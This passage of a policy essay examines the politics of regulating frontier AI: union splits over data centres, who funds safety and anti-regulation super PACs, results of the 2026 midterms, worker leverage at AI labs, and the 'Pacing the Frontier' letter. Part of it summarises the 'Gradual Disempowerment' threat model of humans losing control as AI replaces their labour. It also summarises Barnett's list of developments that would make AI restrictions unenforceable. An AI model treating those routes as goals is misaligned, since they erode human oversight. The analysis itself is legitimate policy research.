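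The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill divided the labour movement. Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* reports that National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants supported it. Building unions opposed it because their members construct data centres. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers gave its members a message to post online that said bans "would eliminate good-paying union jobs". In June the president of North America's Building Trades Unions attended the groundbreaking in Michigan of a large data centre for Oracle and OpenAI that many residents had opposed.

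Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, wants "guardrails on AI" but rejects a moratorium. That may be the only position a federation containing both nurses and electricians can take. Even so, some union leaders criticised a White House proposal in April to issue data-centre permits faster, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026). By October, building unions and businesses had formed a coalition to seek data-centre rules they called "common-sense" (Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers*).

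Many workers seem more willing than the building unions to stop data centre construction. In a survey of 2,511 working-class voters for the advocacy group Working Families Power, 60% wanted a pause while the effects of data centres were studied (The New Republic's *Democrats Are Missing a Huge Opportunity to Win Working-Class Voters*). But an electrician whose next two years of work depend on a data centre has a much stronger reason to call a senator than a voter who merely favours a pause.

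A national pause on data centre construction would affect frontier developers more directly than anything in the AFL-CIO's principles, because training larger models takes more computing power. A single town's ban would mostly move construction elsewhere. Even a national pause would leave existing data centres running and allow companies to build abroad. It could also end once Congress had protected workers and electricity customers, without any test for dangerous capabilities.

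Building unions would probably object to strict limits on frontier training as well, which would reduce demand for new data centres. Nurses have no such conflict, and National Nurses United was a partner in October's walkout to "freeze AI". Safety advocates might therefore do better approaching individual unions than waiting for the whole federation.

### Who pays the campaigners

An organisation's aims may also depend on its funders. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, an AFL-CIO union with about 1.8 million members, announced that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic would provide $23 million for an academy to train teachers in AI. The union now has a reason to avoid a fight with these companies, because they could stop funding the academy. But they don't control the union, whose members pay dues and choose its leadership.

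OpenAI's role in a child-safety coalition is more worrying. OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed competing California ballot measures on children's use of AI, then combined them in January 2026. OpenAI also funded the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, which promoted similar rules. Some groups the coalition asked for support said they hadn't known who was paying for it. The rules may still protect children, but a legislator who saw the coalition's name could easily have mistaken a company's campaign for an independent one.

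Safety-advocacy groups and research organisations rely heavily on a few rich donors. One of the largest funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another is Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. A strict limit on frontier development would probably reduce the value of their investments, so self-interest wouldn't explain their support for one. Self-interest is harder to rule out when a group they fund supports a milder law that Anthropic also wants.

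Dues make unions less dependent on donors, but they don't guarantee that a union will press for safety. The United Mine Workers was funded by its members' dues and still ignored black lung for decades.

### Super PACs for and against regulation

Super PACs are American political groups that may spend unlimited amounts on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped to fund one called Leading the Future, which wants light national rules for AI. Its main rival, Public First, wants stricter rules.

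Public First is hard to describe as independent of the industry. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself has given millions to a connected nonprofit, on condition that the money not go to elections. This condition may not matter much. Suppose the nonprofit has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on lobbying and half on elections. If Anthropic gives it $10 million for lobbying, the nonprofit can spend all of the other donors' $20 million on elections.

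The best test would be a disagreement between Public First and Anthropic. Anthropic's October proposal to override SB 53 would be a good occasion for one.

A third group, Guardrails Alliance, comes closer to being independent. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, reports that technology workers, unions and parents funded it and it had about $5 million when it launched in June. Some of its donors work in the industry, but they give as individuals and want rules that many of their employers oppose.

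### What the money achieved in November 2026

| Group | Spending | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, with two races undecided at the time of the count |
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won |
| Guardrails Alliance | More than $1 million in its best-known races | Three candidates it opposed lost |

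The figures for the two large groups come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, so its better record doesn't show that it was more persuasive. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him in June's Democratic primary, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. The fight also hurt Leading the Future, as OpenAI employees protested and Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million.

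In November, Leading the Future's allies suffered a surprising defeat in South Carolina. Senator Darline Graham lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points, despite $4.8 million from two linked groups, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). NDTV Profit puts the spending at just over $4.1 million. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

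Guardrails Alliance spent heavily against Representative Jimmy Gomez in California and Aaron Flint in Montana, and both candidates lost (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, citing TechCrunch). Guardrails Alliance also spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who lost too (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

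White found that crypto and AI groups had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races that had a winner by the morning after the election. The groups spent $74.7 million on those nine races. But more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in a single Ohio race, so the total is poor evidence of how AI money performed.

It is also unclear how much AI affected the results, because Democrats won all over the country and many of the industry's candidates were Republicans who might have lost anyway. But Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits voters' opposition to data centres with influencing key races, and Miller and colleagues describe winning candidates in Texas and Ohio who campaigned on the issue. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, and two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than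 good.

These voters may still want different laws than safety advocates do. Valerie Foushee, a Democrat whom Public First supported, promised after her victory to regulate chatbots and require federal transparency and technical standards. That might produce useful second-level regulation, but it isn't a promise to limit frontier development.

### The argument that a broad coalition adds strength

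Politicians who fear the industry's money need to know that voters will support them. In September, some Democratic advisers privately told candidates in close races to avoid talking about AI regulation, in case the industry spent heavily against them (Common Dreams' *'F*ck the Consultants'*). After the election, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thought members of Congress would fear voters more than pro-AI spending. Safety advocates probably couldn't have caused that change alone.

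Unions can also get a hearing in both parties. In April, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Representative Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, sent the White House a nonbinding letter asking it to adopt the AFL-CIO's principles (FedScoop's *Federal AI policy needs labor-centric approach, lawmakers tell White House*).

A broad coalition is especially useful for stopping a bill. In June more than 130 groups, including the Service Employees International Union, Common Cause and the Center for Biological Diversity, signed a letter opposing Obernolte and Trahan's first draft of a federal override (Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*). Trahan later softened the override, though the new Democratic majority may explain the change at least as well as the letter does. Protecting the states' powers also protects laws on catastrophic risk, such as SB 53, whatever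 a group's reason for signing.

Some politicians already combine concern about jobs and billionaires with concern about catastrophe. Sanders has proposed pausing both data-centre construction and the training of more powerful models. Senator Jon Ossoff mentioned the risk of human extinction in his victory speech.

### The argument that it changes the goal

Organisations that can all oppose a bill may find it much harder to write one together. A leader of the June campaign listed these harms: chatbots that endanger children, faked sexual images, and automated decisions about health, jobs and war. A law could deal with most of them without affecting how anyone trains a frontier model. Leicht fears that politicians will satisfy a broad movement with such a law.

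California's union package supports his argument, because the unions used their influence to seek rules that matter to their members. Safety advocates can't reasonably complain about that, since unions exist to represent workers. But it means a more powerful coalition won't necessarily reduce catastrophic risk.

One solution would be to trade support. Safety advocates could campaign for bargaining rights and limits on surveillance, while unions campaign for outside audits of frontier models, and each could refuse to support a bill that lacks the other's main demand. A bill with both demands would still be hard to pass in Congress. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it.

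Such an agreement would be hardest to maintain at the end of the negotiations, when opponents offer to accept everything except the clause that would cost them most. In 1970, even negotiators sympathetic to labour dropped the power to shut dangerous plants from the Occupational Safety and Health Act and kept the rest. A coalition that had already secured limits on surveillance and automated dismissal might likewise give up a limit on frontier models.

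## Can workers still exert pressure as AI advances?

Unions can threaten to strike as well as to withhold votes, but a strike threat only works if nobody else can do the work. AI may weaken that threat by doing the work instead. Writers, nurses and dockworkers can disrupt employers that use AI, while the much smaller group of researchers and engineers who build AI can slow its development.

### AI clauses in union contracts

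The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Its members feared that studios would generate a rough script with AI and then pay a writer the lower fee for a rewrite. Under the contract that ended the strike, AI output doesn't count as source material, so it can't reduce a writer's pay or credit. Studios must tell writers if any material they give them was generated by AI, and can't require writers to use AI. The guild didn't win a ban on training AI with its members' scripts, but it kept the right to argue that the contract or the law already forbids this.

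The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which also struck in 2023, won a rule that studios must get an actor's consent before making and using a digital copy of them. Video game performers won similar terms in 2025, after a strike of almost eleven months. They can also suspend consent to new uses of their digital copies during a strike. Without that clause, a company could keep working with copies of the strikers. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and got a six-year contract that rules out fully automated port equipment.

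A contract binds only the union and the employers that sign it. The writers' terms don't protect a novelist, or a patient whose hospital buys faulty diagnostic software. The company that developed the script-writing software hasn't signed the contract, so it can train a more powerful model without asking the guild. A union can sometimes get its terms into law, as SAG-AFTRA did in California in 2024 with an act against vague contracts for digital copies of performers. The act extended some protection to performers outside the union, but it only restricted how companies use AI.

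Writers and artists might put more direct pressure on developers by bargaining over training data. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers and artists form groups to negotiate with AI companies over the use of their work. The groups could ask for limits on what a model does as well as for payment. In principle, they could refuse to license anything to a developer that rejects outside audits. However, developers already have copies of most older work, and any member can sell separately. American competition law might also treat such a group as a cartel, which is why Vincent and colleagues want governments to create exemptions.

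### Protests by the people who build AI

In 2018 Google employees discovered that their company was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone video with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. Although they had no union to bargain for them, about 4,000 signed a letter of protest and around a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

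Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, examined six years of such campaigns in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He thought they had succeeded because AI researchers shared a coherent culture and because companies competed for a small supply of them. A company that lost its best researchers over a military contract could not easily replace them.

Both advantages can disappear. Reis cites some evidence that large AI companies now do more military work with less resistance from their staff. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. The protest over Project Maven changed what Google did, but the project continued with other contractors, so the government could still buy the same work.

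A refusal by one company's staff achieves little if a rival's staff will do the work, which is a reason to organise across companies. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon penalised the company. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating for the work Anthropic had turned down. Nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed an open letter against loosening such limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

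Specialists may also use their leverage for other purposes. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within a week. This was probably the most effective threat AI workers have made. But they wanted to restore a chief executive, and many stood to gain from a share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt. Employees who own part of an AI company lose money if it slows down.

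### Proposals for unions at AI companies

A union could turn occasional protests into lasting pressure, protect members from retaliation, and let them stop work together instead of resigning one by one. Google employees founded the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021, but it has never represented most of the company's staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 people at Google DeepMind in London were trying to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of military contracts.

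The law limits what such a union could demand. American employers have to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over which products to make. American law also doesn't protect supervisors, a category that could include many senior researchers. In Britain, a strike is lawful only if it mainly concerns employment matters. A union at an AI company would therefore have a stronger legal position if it presented safety as a working condition. It might, for example, seek a right to refuse work on a model that had failed a safety test.

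Reis proposes a milder approach, in which researchers help design tools and exercises that let AI workers reflect on the political effects of their work. This might lead to collective action later, but it gives employers no immediate reason to change anything.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory.

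The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. Each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. A company can therefore stop briefly by itself, but a long pause would let its rivals overtake it.

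Anthropic supported the letter. OpenAI told CNN that it agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to government-led work (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Meta declined to comment. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

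In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes a rough count from the day of publication, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter. The signatories were a small share of staff, but they included many of the most senior researchers, who would be hardest to replace.

The signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the wording was much too soft.

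The letter puts collective pressure on a government, and the safety-advocacy group Encode helped to organise it. But it provides little evidence about whether employees can force an AI company to act against its wishes, because the bosses signed too. The signatories also did not threaten to stop work if the government ignored them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would bind all of them. A better test of employees' power would be whether they could stop a training run that they thought dangerous and the company wanted to finish.

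The letter might make such a refusal easier. Suppose each of 500 engineers would stop work if the others did, but not otherwise. If none of them says so, they all carry on. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Worried employees can see from a public list of names that others share their concern, though the list doesn't prove that anyone will strike.

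Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws similarly called on the leading developers to work together. An OpenAI employee who signed the July letter pointed out that companies that agree to slow down may break competition law. That gives even willing companies a reason to want the government's permission.

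### How automation could remove the reason to concede

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their governments even if no AI system ever rebels. The part of their argument that concerns states has five steps:

1. People influence a state in two ways. They vote, and the state also depends on their work, taxes and military service.
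2. This dependence helped to make states responsive. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order.
3. AI could replace much of what people provide. A government could tax AI companies' profits instead of wages, and use machines for policing, fighting and administration.
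4. The state would then lose less by ignoring its citizens. It could also use AI surveillance to stop unrest before it spread.
5. The obvious remedy could make things worse. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they depend on the government but it no longer depends on them.

If 80% of a government's revenue comes from people's work, a general strike that halves the work done costs the government 40% of its revenue while it lasts. If AI companies later pay most of the taxes and only 10% of revenue depends on people's work, the same strike costs 5%. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite concedes because the poor can revolt, so an automated army would similarly reduce the pressure to concede.

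The best evidence for this argument comes from states that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that these governments need little tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of powerful groups. This fits the Persian Gulf monarchies fairly well. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has stayed one. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to produce dictatorship. Many democracies have also abolished conscription without taking away anybody's vote. People the state no longer needs may therefore keep the rights they have, but they could find it harder to win new rights or concessions, such as a limit on frontier AI.

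### How much AI research the companies have automated

AI researchers could lose their leverage early if AI learns to do their jobs. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures come from Anthropic, and the second is based on ratings produced by its own models. The company could have reasons to exaggerate, since rapid automation impresses investors and supports its warnings about the pace of progress.

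Even if the figures are right, they don't show that Anthropic could do without its staff. Suppose everyone at an AI company walks out. If AI leads 26% of the research and can continue unsupervised, the company loses 74% of its research. If people have to supervise that work, as they do at Anthropic, the company loses nearly all its research. The staff's leverage therefore depends mainly on whether AI can continue without them, not on how much of the work it does.

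One outside test suggests AI can't yet do research reliably. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to prove much, and newer models have come out since.

Specialists might get little warning before their bargaining position weakens. In a simple economic model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as AI takes over some tasks, presumably because the remaining human tasks become more valuable. Wages then collapse before AI can do everything. If bargaining power follows the same path, AI researchers may be close to the peak of theirs.

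### Pressure that does not depend on work

People don't need a job to vote. Most pensioners no longer work, but governments in rich democracies are reluctant to cut pensions because so many pensioners vote. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue while mattering less, as politicians come to rely on AI for advice and laws become too complicated for people to understand. That seems possible in the long run, but in the elections of November 2026, candidates still competed for voters who were worried about AI.

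Consumer pressure is less secure, because most people get their spending money from wages. Household spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, so companies have good reason to care about it now. They would have much less reason to fear a boycott by people who had lost most of their income.

Local permits don't depend on anyone's labour. In February 2024 a Chilean environmental court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre in Santiago because the assessment had left out the effects of climate change on the local groundwater. Google withdrew the design and said it would use air cooling instead. In Ireland, where data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024, the regulator now requires new ones to provide their own generation or storage. Marciniak (2026) describes both cases in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social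 Transformation*. They show that courts and regulators can impose costs on very large companies, but both decisions concerned water or electricity and did not affect which models anyone could train.

Job losses might also cause people to organise. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes many feedback loops that worsen the problem and hardly any that slow it down. Jedlička thinks people will respond to what they expect AI to do, and that the greatest disruption may come before the technology does. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

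This objection is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and resist, but they mostly explain why resistance would be difficult. Workers have often fought new machines, but Jedlička shows only that conflict is likely, not that the public would win. Timing probably matters a lot, because people who have already lost their jobs can march and vote but can't strike, while those who expect to lose their jobs still have wages, workplaces and perhaps a union.

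### The argument that time is short

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* lists a lack of urgency among the reasons governments have not yet paused AI development. The group says people underestimate how fast AI is advancing. If the group is right, a movement could become strong enough to win a law only after the law has stopped being useful.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes 15 developments that could make it harder for governments to restrict AI. He assumes that governments would ban any training run above a set amount of computing power and monitor the large data centres where such runs take place. The developments include smuggled chips, more efficient training methods, the public release of a dangerous model, and growing dependence on AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt.

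Training an AI model to a given level of ability takes less computing power each year, with estimates of the yearly drop ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, the same job would need about 370 in three years at the slowest rate, and inspectors might still find them. At the fastest rate, it would need only one. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it, and a government can't easily prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy.

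Barnett rates most of the technical changes as difficult or almost impossible to reverse, but he thinks some of the political obstacles, such as the companies' influence and states' refusal to accept inspections, are reversible. A late movement might therefore persuade a government that could no longer enforce a ban. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, and recommends acting early for that reason. This argument could justify early action almost regardless of the evidence, but his immediate proposals are fairly modest. They include keeping track of chips and requiring companies to report what their systems can do, which a movement could demand long before it was strong enough to win a pause.

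### What the campaign against slavery suggests about speed

Some AI campaigners take hope from the British campaign against slavery, which began in 1787 and took 20 years to end the slave trade and 51 years to end slavery fully in most British colonies. At the same speed, PauseAI, founded in 2023, would win its first major victory in 2043 and its second in 2074.

A campaign that took 20 years would be in time under some AI forecasts but too late under others. An OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that many experts thought an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was plausible within two years. By contrast, the median expert in a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute expected human-level AI around 2050, assuming it arrives this century. However, the survey used a demanding definition of human-level AI, and the institute thinks its experts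 have been underestimating progress.

The abolitionists won over the public in less than 20 years. In 1788 Parliament limited how many enslaved people a ship could carry. By 1792 about 390,000 people had signed petitions against the trade and perhaps 300,000 were refusing to buy sugar grown by slaves. That April the House of Commons voted to end the trade gradually. The House of Lords then delayed the bill, and war with France and fear of revolution made reform look dangerous. Worsening relations between the United States and China could delay an AI campaign in the same way.

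The campaigners in Britain also could not stop work on the plantations, but enslaved people could, at terrible risk. A revolt in Jamaica that began as a strike at Christmas 1831 drew in tens of thousands, and many historians think it hastened the 1833 act that abolished slavery. West Virginia's coal miners, who could legally stop work, changed a law within weeks. The power to stop work would most help a movement that needs quick results, but it is also the power automation is most likely to take away.
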